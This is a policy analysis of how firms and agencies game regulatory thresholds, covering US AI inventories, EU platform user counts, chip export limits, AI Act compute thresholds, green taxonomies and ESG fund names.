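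The Energy Department was probably correcting an overcautious label, since a general office assistant is hardly the principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights. The timing looks suspicious, but a deadline also makes officials read their own entries closely. The fund managers' move away from the dark green label is also consistent with correction rather than gaming.

The Department of Homeland Security's (DHS) labelling is harder to defend. The department missed the April deadline and published a revised inventory in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and deleted the safeguard information it had already supplied. Immigration and Customs Enforcement moved a licence-plate tool back to "pilot", although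 it had been in operation since September 2025, and deleted its safeguard fields too. In January, the same agency had listed a translation tool as pre-deployment, but it later said that officers had been using the tool since June 2025.

DHS also upgraded one use, an airport screening tool, and justified another downgrade by describing a visa database as an advanced search function. But most of the changes were downgrades, and the department had made similar changes before. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* notes that in 2024 it first classed 33% of its uses as affecting safety or rights, then cut the figure to 20%. An analysis published by Just Security, an online law and policy journal, found that DHS had excluded some uses from that category because a person reviewed the output. The 2025 memorandum made that argument harder to use, and DHS now relies on the phrase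 "principal basis" instead.

The evidence of deliberate under-classification is strongest at DHS, but a pattern of lighter labels with missing reasons does not prove intent, because poor record-keeping is common across the government. GAO, the congressional audit office, found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 agencies' inventories for fiscal year 2022, and two agencies had listed software that was not AI. Enforcement is weak. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some required information about safeguards, and agencies that missed the April deadline kept their tools running.

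The 110 rebutted presumptions are the closest precedent for the exemptions that providers will register under the AI Act's filter. They suggest that the vaguest ground will attract the most claims. An authority could start by checking claims under the filter's "preparatory task" condition, and providers whose stated purpose became narrower while their product stayed the same. Companies would have stronger motives than the agencies to claim exemptions, since they have money at stake and will not have to publish their reasons.

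### Definitions and scores

Regulators can also narrow a definition themselves, which has the same effect as many companies relabelling at once. In 2024, California's privacy regulator proposed rules for technology whose output is a key factor in a human decision. The version it adopted in 2025 covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that no person is meaningfully involved. To count as involved, a person must understand the output, consider other relevant information and have the authority to change the result. A business can therefore take its technology out of the category by appointing a qualified reviewer, and the regulator will have to check whether that person actually reviews the decisions.

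Illinois relies less on such a boundary. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) describes amendments to the state's Human Rights Act, in force since January 2026, that prohibit discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and require employers to give notice when they use AI in those decisions. Because the law forbids the discrimination itself, an employer gains less from how it labels a system, although the duty to give notice still depends on the employer admitting that it uses AI.

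Canada uses a score rather than a single verbal test. Its federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires departments to complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and publish the results. Answers add points for risk, and the total as a percentage of the maximum determines which of four levels applies, with boundaries at 25%, 50% and 75%. Higher levels carry more duties, and at the top two a person must make the final decision.

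Departments also earn points for safeguards. Under the 2025 scoring, a department that earned at least 80% of these points had its risk score cut by 15%. A system with a risk score of 58% would drop from level III to level II if the department's share of the points rose from 79% to 80%. One more favourable answer about consultation or data quality could therefore remove the requirement for a human decision, although the system would pose much the same risk.

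The people who answer the questions often work for the department that wants the system, so the 80% threshold invites gaming. But a cluster of departments just above it would not prove gaming, because the rule is meant to reward departments for adding safeguards. A reviewer would have to check whether the safeguards exist. Canada's published answers at least give the reviewer specific claims to check, unlike a two-sentence federal justification or a New York employer that publishes nothing.

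## Setting a numerical threshold

Firms and officials can argue about what verbal tests such as "preparatory task" and "a principal basis" mean. A numerical threshold removes much of that argument. A firm can tell in advance which duties it will have, and an inspector needs only a measurement to check. But the firm also learns exactly how much it must change to avoid those duties, so the number becomes a target. The harm depends mainly on how cheaply firms can change the measured quantity without changing the risk.

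### Cars that just qualify

American car regulation offers some of the clearest evidence. The federal Gas Guzzler Tax rises in steps as fuel economy falls. A manufacturer pays nothing on a car rated at 22.5 miles per gallon or more, $1,000 on one rated just below that, and up to $7,700 on the least efficient models. Mandatory window labels also have steps because they round ratings to whole numbers, so a car rated 29.5 is labeled 30.

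*Car notches* (Sallee and Slemrod, 2012) studied how manufacturers responded to both policies. A rating of 22.5 has no engineering advantage over one of 22.4, so ratings would be spread evenly across the steps if manufacturers ignored them. Instead, the study found that manufacturers made precise adjustments to ratings so that cars just qualified for the better treatment. They did this for the labels as well as the tax, which suggests they also thought a slightly better number in the showroom was worth some effort.

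Manufacturers make this effort because of how the tax is calculated. Over 150,000 miles, a car rated at 22.5 miles per gallon uses about 30 gallons less fuel than one rated at 22.4, and the manufacturer saves $1,000 in tax. Improving a car from 21.6 to 22.4 saves about 250 gallons but doesn't reduce the tax. For a model that sells 20,000 a year, going from 22.4 to 22.5 saves the manufacturer $20 million a year, which pays for a lot of work on tyres and lubricants.

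Manufacturers can also change which scale applies to a car. According to Yew and colleagues, Chrysler designed a small 2001 model to count as a light truck, a category with less burdensome requirements than passenger cars. A numerical threshold is of limited help while firms can still argue about what it applies to, and there have been several such disputes under EU platform law.

### Disputes over how many users a platform has

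The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online content, places its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Companies count their own users and publish the figure every six months. The European Commission then decides which services to designate, and it can use information other than the company's count.

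The messaging app Telegram reported 41 million EU users for the six months to February 2024, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU in touch with Telegram as it nears criterion* (2024). Engadget's *EU officials believe Telegram lied about user numbers to skirt regulation* reported that by that August the European Commission's research centre was trying to establish the true number. The Commission later told the European Parliament that it had not designated Telegram but was watching platforms with growing numbers. A count 9% below the threshold could be honest or understated to avoid designation, and only an independent measurement can show which.

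The fashion retailer Zalando disputed which users to count. It sells its own stock alongside products from other sellers, and only hosting those sellers makes it an online platform under the DSA. Zalando put the platform's users at about 30 million, based on the value of those sellers' sales. The Commission counted all the site's visitors, more than 83 million.

The EU's General Court sided with the Commission against Zalando in September 2025. *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, explains that Zalando could not tell which visitors had seen information from outside sellers, partly because a product sold by both Zalando and an outside seller had a single page. The Commission could therefore treat all visitors as having seen it. A company that mixes regulated and unregulated activity without keeping separate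 records thus has all its visitors counted, which removes an incentive to keep poor records.

The Court also accepted a loose definition of a user. Garot (2026) explains in her review of the case law, *On the importance of “average monthly active recipients” (AMAR)*, that a platform must count people who never register or buy anything, but may set a minimum visit length of 3 to 45 seconds, depending on the service. As a result, two platforms with identical traffic could report quite different numbers. The Court thought overcounting did little harm because designation depends only on crossing the threshold, while undercounting would defeat the law's purpose.

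User numbers also determine the fee that the largest platforms pay for their supervision. Meta and TikTok challenged their fees, and the General Court annulled the decisions because the Commission should have set its counting method in a delegated act, a binding rule it adopts under powers in the law. The Court wanted one method for every purpose and gave the Commission a year to adopt it. The Commission has appealed those rulings, and Zalando has appealed the ruling in its own case. Brandstätter (2026) points out in *EU platform user-counting rules create legal uncertainty beyond Big Tech* that, in the meantime, the missing method could determine whether smaller services and those that combine several functions cross the threshold.

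WhatsApp combines private messaging with a separate feature, Channels, which broadcasts to large audiences. In January 2026 the European Commission designated WhatsApp a Very Large Online Platform because Channels had reached 45 million users (European Commission, *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform*, 2026).

A company near the threshold may still report a figure above it. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced three more designations in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, classing ChatGPT as a search engine. *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (Rijo, 2026) gives the companies' own figures as 57.2 million users for Reddit and 46.6 million for Roblox, a gaming platform. Roblox was less than 4% over the threshold, and requiring a slightly longer visit to count someone as a user might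 have put it under, but it reported the higher number. This one case is little evidence about companies that reported a lower one.

### One browser or three

A company can also keep a count low by dividing its product. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets competition rules for "gatekeepers", large companies that control how other businesses reach customers. The Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper for a service if the company has an EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion, and the service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.

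In July 2023 Apple told the Commission that its Safari browser was three browsers, for the iPhone, iPad and Mac, and that only the iPhone version met the thresholds. It argued that each was built into a different operating system and that people browse differently on a phone and a computer. It also noted that the iPad and Mac versions had a sidebar the iPhone version lacked. Apple made a similar argument about its five app stores.

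The European Commission rejected both claims in *Cases DMA.100013 Apple* (2023). It reasoned that people use every version of Safari to reach websites, and that the differences between versions came from the devices. Passwords and bookmarks synchronise between the versions, and website developers get one set of tools and guidelines. The Commission also cited Apple's own website, which advertised "Same Safari. Different device", as evidence against Apple's position. A brochure can likewise count against an AI provider's stated purpose.

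Article 13 of the DMA supports this approach. If a company splits a service by contractual, commercial, technical or any other means to get around the thresholds, the Commission can designate it anyway. In July 2026 the General Court (2026) upheld the treatment of the app stores as one service and linked that treatment to Article 13. Apple had shown that people used the stores at different rates and for different kinds of app, but they used all of them to obtain apps. Apple did not contest the Safari finding in that case.

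The Commission accepted part of Apple's argument, agreeing that the iPhone and iPad had separate operating systems because an operating system is tied to the hardware it controls. This left the iPad's system below the user threshold, but the Commission can also designate services that fall short of the thresholds. After an investigation, it designated the iPad's system in April 2024 because the number of business users exceeded the threshold elevenfold and the number of ordinary users was close to the threshold and rising.

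A threshold can also capture services that do not warrant designation. Apple's iMessage met the user thresholds, but Apple argued that businesses did not depend on it to reach customers. After an investigation, the Commission decided in February 2024 not to designate it. Some errors in both directions are tolerable if a threshold only creates a presumption and someone has time to examine the exceptions.

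### Chips built to fit an export limit

The clearest case of designing around a threshold in AI involves hardware. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence if it had both a processing score of at least 4,800 (its speed multiplied by the precision of its calculations) and a speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips.

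Nvidia's A100 exceeded the first limit and exactly met the second. Within weeks the company offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing score but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. It later offered a similarly modified version of its newer H100. Slower links hamper training runs that spread work over thousands of chips, but each chip could still calculate as fast as before.

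| Chip | Processing score | Link speed (GB/s) | Position under the controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted from October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Exportable until October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | Restricted from October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | Exportable until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Exportable until April 2025, then by licence |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | Case-by-case licences under a January 2026 rule |

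In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the link-speed test and restricted every data-centre chip with a score of 4,800 or more. It also set lower score limits for denser chips, measuring density as the score divided by the chip's area. Without these lower limits, a seller could have offered several small chips, each scoring under 4,800, for the buyer to combine. Article 13 of the DMA similarly bars platform companies from dividing up their services to avoid its thresholds.

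Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which controls on chips of its density began. Officials had not limited memory speed, which matters more for running a finished model than for training one, and the H20's memory was faster than the H100's. In April 2025 the department told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. Both designs were lawful, and officials took about a year to respond to the first and longer to respond to the second.

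Policy then changed direction for reasons that had little to do with gaming. In August 2025 the US government agreed to license the H20 in return for 15% of the revenue, and in December President Trump said he would allow sales of the far stronger H200 for a 25% share. A January 2026 rule provides for case-by-case review of chips with a score under 21,000 and memory speed under 6,500 gigabytes per second, subject to conditions that include independent testing. The rule takes account of memory speed, which the H20 had exploited, but sets the limit well above the H20's speed.

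### The compute thresholds for AI models

AI laws apply the same kind of limit to models based on training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train them. A regulator can estimate it before the model exists because developers plan large training runs in advance.

| Rule | Compute test | Further test | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | More than 10^23 FLOP | Can generate language, images or video | Documentation, copyright policy |
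| EU, systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP | None, but the provider can contest it | Risk assessment, incident reporting, security |
| EU, modified model | More than a third of the original's compute | None | The modifier becomes a provider |
| California, frontier model | More than 10^26 FLOP | Heavier duties above $500 million annual revenue | Safety reports; a published safety framework for large firms |
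| New York, frontier model | More than 10^26 FLOP | $500 million annual revenue | Safety plan, incident reporting |

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and legislators then amended it to follow California's definitions. The amended act applies from 1 January 2027. Both laws set a threshold ten times higher than the EU's for systemic risk.

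Under the EU's AI Act, a model that meets the 10^25 threshold is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", defined as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidance, notes that notification may therefore be due before training ends.

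With its notification, a provider can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. The provider bears the burden of proof, as Apple did with iMessage. The obvious argument is that the model lags behind the leaders. More providers can make this argument each year, because the definition depends on the most advanced models while the threshold stays fixed.

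The rule for modified models is meant to spare firms that merely adapt someone else's model. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains that a firm becomes a provider only if its modification takes more than a third of the compute used for the original. For firms that cannot find out how much compute the original used, the overview gives fixed thresholds of a third of 10^23 or of 10^25. A firm that exceeds the threshold when modifying a systemic-risk model takes on all the systemic-risk duties.

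Under the one-third threshold, if the original model took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, another company could use 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP to modify it without becoming a provider, although that is nearly twice the amount that triggers the presumption for a new model. Few companies would use that much, but the modifications that most change a model's behaviour, such as training it to stop refusing dangerous requests, can take a tiny fraction of the one-third threshold.

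### A model just under 10^25

Suppose a company plans to train a language model with 100 billion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) on 16 trillion tokens (fragments of text). A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, which gives 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The company also expects to use 3 × 10^23 FLOP to generate artificial training text and another 3 × 10^23 for post-training, the later stage that teaches the model to follow instructions and solve problems. The total is 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, about 2% over the 10^25 threshold.

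The developer could train on 5% less text, which would lower the total compute to 9.7 × 10^24 floating-point operations, and the presumption would no longer apply. Scaling laws that OpenAI researchers published in 2020 suggest that a model's prediction error falls with roughly the twentieth root of compute, so the error would rise by about a quarter of 1%. No customer would notice, and the risk would be the same, whereas avoiding the Gas Guzzler Tax at least saved 30 gallons of fuel.

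The provider could also lower its compute count without changing the model. If it obtained the artificial text from another firm and argued that the operations used to make it were not its own, its total would be 9.9 × 10^24. How much this helps depends on the counting rules in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The rules cover compute that contributes to a model's capabilities over its life cycle, including compute used for the provider's own artificial data and post-training, so a provider cannot stay under the threshold by dividing one run into stages.

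Honest estimates also vary. A company can instead estimate compute from its hardware, multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the hours they ran and the average share of top speed they achieved. For 8,000 H100 chips running for 42 days, an average of 30% gives 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP and 40% gives 1.15 × 10^25. The guidelines accept an estimate that the provider believes is accurate to within 30%, so it would be hard to fault a company for choosing the lower figure.

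As with the high-risk duties, only firms near the threshold have a reason to cut their training compute by a few per cent to stay below it. These are the smaller developers just behind the leaders, some of them European. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies. That would help those firms more than cutting compute would.

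### How many models are above the line

Published counts of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP disagree. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a compliance vendor, reported in April that the database of Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute, held 12 notable models above that threshold. A month later, the vendor's *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) put Epoch's count at more than 30. Epoch had already counted more than 30 by mid-2025, so the figure of 12 probably covers only some of them. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the months after April.

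Far fewer models had passed the American threshold of 10^26. Epoch's estimates for 2025 put only a handful above it, including xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and the total will have grown since.

The counts are uncertain because most leading developers no longer publish how much compute they use to train their models. OpenAI withheld the figure for GPT-4 in 2023, citing competition and safety, and other American laboratories did the same. But Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published the chip-hours for its V3 model. When developers don't disclose this information, Epoch estimates compute from hardware, training time and spending.

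The AI Act requires providers to record the compute in technical documents that the Commission's AI Office can request but the public cannot see. Outside researchers therefore cannot look for bunching below 10^25 the way Sallee and Slemrod looked for it among cars. The AI Office could detect a cluster there, but only if it asked providers below the threshold for their figures.

### What compute misses when nobody is gaming

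Compute would be an imperfect measure of risk even if every developer ignored the threshold, partly because training methods improve. Epoch estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At the central rate, the requirement falls about 23-fold in three years, so a developer could match a model trained with 10^25 FLOP using only 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP. At the ends of the range, the fall is 6-fold or nearly 150-fold.

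Post-training is another reason, because it can add a lot of capability with little compute. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to fit the 2022 US export limit. Outside estimates put the training run at 3 to 4 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the EU's threshold. DeepSeek then turned V3 into R1, a step-by-step reasoning model that rivalled OpenAI's best released model in early 2025, using about 147,000 more chip-hours, around 5% of what V3 had used. R1 therefore stayed well below the EU's threshold.

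Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a stronger one, reduces training compute further. DeepSeek trained several small models on about 800,000 examples written mostly by R1. One of them, with 32 billion parameters, solved 73% of the problems in a demanding school mathematics competition, compared with 80% for R1. If the examples averaged 10,000 tokens, each pass through them took about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a five-thousandth of the EU's threshold. The small model also needed a base model, but training that took far less than 10^25 FLOP.

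The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered frontier models and any model distilled from one at a compute cost of more than $5 million. Distillation on DeepSeek's scale costs much less, so the rule would not have covered it.

Training compute also leaves out the compute a model uses when it answers. A reasoning model can perform much better if the user lets it work for longer, even though its weights stay the same.

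Compute is still informative. At any given time, the most capable models tend to be those that used the most compute, and the cost of compute limits how many developers can build them. The relationship between compute and capability is weaker across models from different years, and a fixed threshold applies the same number to all of them.

Critics of the 10^25 threshold disagree about whether it should rise or fall. If the concern is what the newest models might do that no earlier model could, the threshold should rise as the leading models advance, and the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities supports that reading. If the concern is a fixed ability, such as giving useful help to someone making a biological weapon, the threshold should fall, because the same ability takes less compute each year. Since a single threshold cannot do both, legislators should state which danger it is meant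 to address.

### Keeping a threshold useful

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly present them as a first filter for deciding which models officials should examine. This defense is reasonable for models above the threshold, because the regulator receives a notification for each one and can consider the provider's objections. Models below the threshold go unexamined unless someone has the power and staff to examine them.

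The Commission can designate a model below the 10^25 FLOP threshold on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of independent scientists, using criteria that include the model's size, benchmark results and number of users. A model available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a high impact on the market. A provider whose model was trained with 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP therefore avoids the presumption, but the Commission could still place the model in the higher tier.

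Designation is slow, though. The Commission took almost eight months to designate the iPad's operating system, even though it was a long-established product and Apple had already supplied the data. An AI provider may replace its model within that time. The power to designate would better deter providers from keeping training compute just under the threshold if the AI Office routinely asked for the compute figures of models a little below it, say from 5 × 10^24 floating-point operations upwards. Providers already have to keep those figures, so the request would take them little work.

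Another remedy is to update the number, which the Commission can do by delegated act without reopening the AI Act. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), a legal news summary from February, listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. By April the Commission had not committed to a change, according to Bertuzzi, although experts and national governments had urged one and enforcement was due to begin in August. In California, a state agency must recommend changes to the definitions each year from 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

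Updating the threshold makes planning harder for companies, which schedule training runs months ahead and need to know which rules will apply. A regulator could reduce this uncertainty by publishing a formula instead of a number, such as a tenth of the size of the largest training run reported to it in the previous year. A formula would also make it harder for developers to stay just below the threshold, since they could not be sure where it would fall. However, it would suit only a law concerned with the newest capabilities, because the threshold would rise even when older dangerous capabilities became cheaper to reproduce.

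A different approach is to regulate the company instead of the model, using a revenue threshold. Auditors check revenue, and a company will not turn away customers worth hundreds of millions of dollars to stay below a limit. Once a company is covered, the rules apply whether it reached a capability through a huge training run, post-training that uses little compute, or distillation, and it cannot escape them by releasing one model just under a model threshold.

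California's law combines a compute test with a revenue test. It covers only developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and it places heavier duties on those with more than $500 million in revenue. The revenue test is harder to game, and it counts affiliates' revenue, so a group cannot avoid it by moving its AI laboratory into a subsidiary. But the law does not cover a large company that never exceeds the compute threshold, however capable its models become.

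A revenue threshold can also take effect late. California looks at the previous calendar year, so a laboratory that earns $480 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 does not face the heavier duties until 2028. A well-funded start-up can build a very capable model before it sells anything. A threshold based on compute or research spending would identify such a company sooner. New York's legislature originally set one at $100 million in total spending on training compute, but the amendments replaced it with a revenue test. Spending is easier to disguise than revenue, though, because a company can book the cost to a cloud partner or a parent company.

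Company-based triggers suit general-purpose models because few firms can afford to build the leading ones. They would be of little use for the AI Act's high-risk tier, because a company with 20 employees can sell a CV-ranking tool that affects thousands of applicants.

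## Adding a middle tier

Legislators often reduce the notch between two tiers by adding a category in between, which they call "amber", "transition" or "light green". A middle tier gives firms that cannot reach the top tier a target, but firms that could reach the top can then settle for the middle at lower cost.

Suppose a green label is worth €10 million to a company and an amber label €6 million. Company A must spend €8 million to qualify for green or €3 million for amber. Company B must spend €15 million for green or €4 million for amber. If green is the only label, A earns it for a gain of €2 million and B does nothing. If amber is added, B cleans up enough to earn it, also for a gain of €2 million. But A switches from green to amber, because amber gives it a gain of €3 million instead of €2 million.

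An end date for amber can lead the two companies to choose differently. If amber expires early enough to be worth €4.5 million, B gains €0.5 million from it, while A gains €1.5 million and does better by going green. If amber is worth less than €4 million, B has no reason to choose it either. To set the date, legislators need to know roughly what each kind of firm would spend, and firms have reason to exaggerate their costs.

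### Polluting activities inside the green category

The EU Taxonomy officially has no middle tier, because an activity either meets its criteria or does not. But Article 10(2) of the regulation allows "transitional activities", which pollute but have no feasible low-carbon alternative. Their emissions must match the best performance in the industry, and they must not hold back cleaner alternatives or lock in polluting equipment. The Commission must review their criteria at least every three years. For example, cars emitting less than 50 grams of CO₂ per kilometre qualified until the end of 2025, and since then only zero-emission cars have.

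Companies label transitional revenue in their reports but add it to the same total as revenue from wind farms. In March 2022 the Commission's expert advisers, the Platform on Sustainable Finance, proposed an explicit amber tier for activities with intermediate performance. The Commission did not adopt the proposal, and by then it was defending the most disputed use of the transitional category.

### Gas and nuclear power

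Commission Delegated Regulation 2022/1214 has let some gas and nuclear power count as transitional since January 2023. France wanted nuclear power included and Germany wanted gas. The expert advisers opposed the draft, and Austria and Luxembourg threatened to sue. In July 2022, 278 members of the European Parliament voted to block the measure, short of the 353 needed, and 328 voted to let it stand. Austria sued, and the General Court dismissed its case in September 2025.

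A gas plant whose life-cycle emissions are below 100 grams of CO₂ equivalent per kilowatt-hour qualifies without further conditions, though without carbon capture no plant burning fossil gas comes close. Other gas plants can qualify only if they receive their construction permit by the end of 2030 and meet several conditions:

- They replace a coal or oil plant, with at most 15% more capacity.
- The replacement cuts emissions by at least 55% over the new plant's lifetime.
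- They switch entirely to renewable or low-carbon gas by the end of 2035.
- The country has committed to phasing out coal power.
- Their direct emissions stay below 270 grams per kilowatt-hour, or below a yearly average of 550 kilograms per kilowatt of capacity over 20 years.

The last condition allows more gas burning than it appears to. A modern gas plant that produces only electricity emits about 340 grams per kilowatt-hour, so it fails the 270-gram test. Under the alternative test, it could run for about 1,600 hours a year, less than a fifth of the time. But that limit is averaged over 20 years, so a plant that burned gas for eight years and clean hydrogen for the next twelve could run for about 4,000 hours a year on gas. If the hydrogen never arrived, the plant would already have used up its whole 20-year allowance.

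An independent verifier must therefore report every year on the plant's emissions and on whether it is still on course to switch fuel. New nuclear plants need a construction permit by 2045 and must be in a country that has a plan to have a disposal site for high-level waste running by 2050.

These conditions limit how much gas revenue companies can report as aligned with the Taxonomy. An existing gas plant that did not replace a coal or oil plant fails however efficient it is, so its owner must report the revenue as covered by the Taxonomy but not aligned with it. The objection that the Commission opened the category to gas in general is therefore weak. The complaint about the label is stronger, because a gas plant that meets the conditions is counted in the same total as a solar farm, and an investor who wants to avoid gas has to check what the total includes. An explicit amber band would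 have solved that problem.

### Traffic lights in Southeast Asia

Governments in Southeast Asia, where coal supplies much of the electricity, included an amber category from the start. The taxonomy of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) classifies power generation by life-cycle emissions. The green band goes up to 100 grams per kilowatt-hour, the first amber band up to 425, and the second up to 510. Many gas plants qualify as amber without replacing anything.

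The Monetary Authority of Singapore published the Singapore-Asia Taxonomy in December 2023. It sorts activities in eight sectors into green, amber and ineligible categories. In many sectors, the amber category has an end date, after which an activity has to meet the green criteria. The taxonomy also lets a company label an investment in cutting emissions as transitional when the plant itself does not yet qualify.

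Both taxonomies have criteria for closing coal plants early, which the EU Taxonomy lacks because it excludes coal power altogether. A bank can use the label for a loan that helps an owner retire a plant early, but an owner who kept the plant running would lose the label because generating electricity from coal does not qualify.

Indonesia's financial regulator set a different boundary in its February 2024 taxonomy, which lets captive coal plants, those supplying a single industrial site such as a nickel smelter, qualify as transitional if they serve the processing of minerals needed for clean technology. The conditions resemble those of a 2022 presidential regulation that lets companies keep building such plants if the plants cut emissions by 35% within ten years and close by 2050. The argument is that batteries require nickel, and the grid cannot supply the power smelters need.

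A company that opened a captive plant in 2026 could run it for 24 years, so its end date would fall outside any planning period that matters to a lender. The owner might have built the plant anyway, since nickel pays for it. In that case, in terms of the earlier example, the label goes to a company that has moved in neither direction.

### What fund managers did when names got rules

The best evidence on whether firms crowd into an easier category comes from the names of investment funds. The share of EU retail funds with environmental, social or governance (ESG) terms in their names rose from 5% in 2019 to 15% by mid-2024. ESMA (2026) reports that funds adding such a term attracted 9% more inflows, or 16% more if the term was environmental. The SFDR categories, which few investors understood, had no comparable effect.

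In May 2024 the regulator issued guidelines that set conditions for funds using certain groups of words, and existing funds had until 21 May 2025 to comply. Funds using words from any group must devote at least 80% of their investments to the characteristics they advertise and exclude tobacco, controversial weapons and companies that violate social safeguards. The other conditions differ by group.

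| Words in the name | Funds in early 2024 | Fossil-fuel exclusions | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Transition", and social or governance terms | 425 | None | For "transition", a clear and measurable path |
| Environmental terms, including "ESG", and "impact" | 2,472 | Yes | For "impact", a positive and measurable effect |
| "Sustainable" and similar | 1,062 | Yes | At least half in sustainable investments |

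The exclusions, which come from the EU rules for climate benchmarks, bar companies that earn at least 1% of their revenue from coal, 10% from oil or 50% from gas, and those that earn half or more from high-emission electricity. A manager who held oil companies in a "sustainable" fund could keep them by renaming it a "transition" fund, provided the fund could show a transition path.

For its first assessment, ESMA (2025) collected notices to shareholders from the 25 largest managers in the EU. The notices covered 924 funds with €840 billion in assets. Managers renamed 600 of the funds and changed the investment policy of 530, including about a third of the renamed funds. Roughly 400 funds therefore changed only their name, and about 330 changed only their policy. Some of the policy changes may only have put in writing what the manager already did.

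Sixty-one percent of the renamed funds dropped every ESG term, and 21% moved to a group with easier conditions. In the most common such move, 104 funds switched from "sustainable" to "ESG". They kept the same fossil-fuel exclusions but no longer had to hold half their portfolio in sustainable investments.

ESMA's later presentation shows how fossil-fuel holdings shifted between groups of funds. The amounts below are investments in companies that breach the exclusions, grouped by the names of the funds that held them. The amounts changed only because funds changed their names.

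| Words in the fund's name | Before renaming (€ billion) | After renaming (€ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| "Sustainable" and similar | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Environmental terms and "impact" | 15.0 | 4.7 |
| "Transition", social or governance terms | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| No ESG term | 0.2 | 11.1 |

Fossil-fuel holdings in the easier category grew by only €0.5 billion, while almost €11 billion went to funds that had left the scheme. Morningstar Sustainalytics, the data company's ratings arm, found that "transition" was the third most frequently added term among 880 renamed funds, while "screened" was the first. Almost half of the funds in ESMA's sample that dropped all ESG terms adopted "Screened", "Scored", "Select", "Advanced" or "Committed". Funds can use any of these words without meeting conditions, though several still suggest to customers that somebody has checked the portfolio.

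The regulator and its critics agree on the amounts, but their estimates are not independent, because ESMA used Urgewald's lists of fossil-fuel companies. Urgewald's *Greenwashing in ESG Funds* (2026), a press release about a study by campaign groups, estimates that managers kept €11.4 billion of fossil-fuel investments by renaming their funds, more than 60% of the investments affected. Urgewald calls the renaming a loophole, while ESMA considers it mainly a success because a fund that stops calling itself sustainable no longer misleads anyone. ESMA says it will monitor the words that funds now use instead.

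Both views have some support. Each additional percentage point that a fund held in excluded companies raised the probability that its manager would rename it by about 1.8 percentage points. The renamed funds ended up with plainer names, which is what a labelling rule should achieve. Funds that kept their ESG terms cut their exposure to excluded companies by 40% after the guidelines came out, more than other funds did. But a customer who reads "Screened" as a weaker form of "ESG" loses the rule's protection without knowing it.

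The effect on the whole market was moderate. Morningstar (2025) estimated that managers rebranded at least 880 funds, or 19% of those affected, by May 2025, and that the number of funds with ESG terms fell by only about 8%, to 4,220. ESMA found a larger drop, from 4,000 to 3,300 by the third quarter of 2025, but it used a different sample and a longer period.

Funds also changed their names for reasons other than fossil-fuel exposure. Index funds usually dropped the terms altogether, often because the index they tracked had changed its name. Funds with managers based in the United States, where "ESG" had become politically contentious, were about twice as likely to change their name as other funds with similar holdings.

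### Three new fund categories

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed building a middle tier into the SFDR itself. Three voluntary categories, sustainable, transition and ESG basics, would replace the light-green and dark-green articles. A fund in any of them would have to invest at least 70% of its portfolio in line with its stated strategy. According to Energy Daily, the proposal would bar sustainable funds from holding companies active in fossil fuels. Transition funds could not hold companies that earned significant revenue from coal or were expanding their fossil-fuel activities, and ESG basics funds would only have to avoid companies with significant income from coal.

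Negotiators dropped the bar on expansion. The table shows how the condition for holding an oil or gas company in a transition fund changed during the negotiations.

| Stage | Condition for a company that is expanding fossil-fuel production |
|---|---|
| Commission, November 2025 | Excluded |
| Council, June 2026 | At least 20% of capital spending meets the EU Taxonomy |
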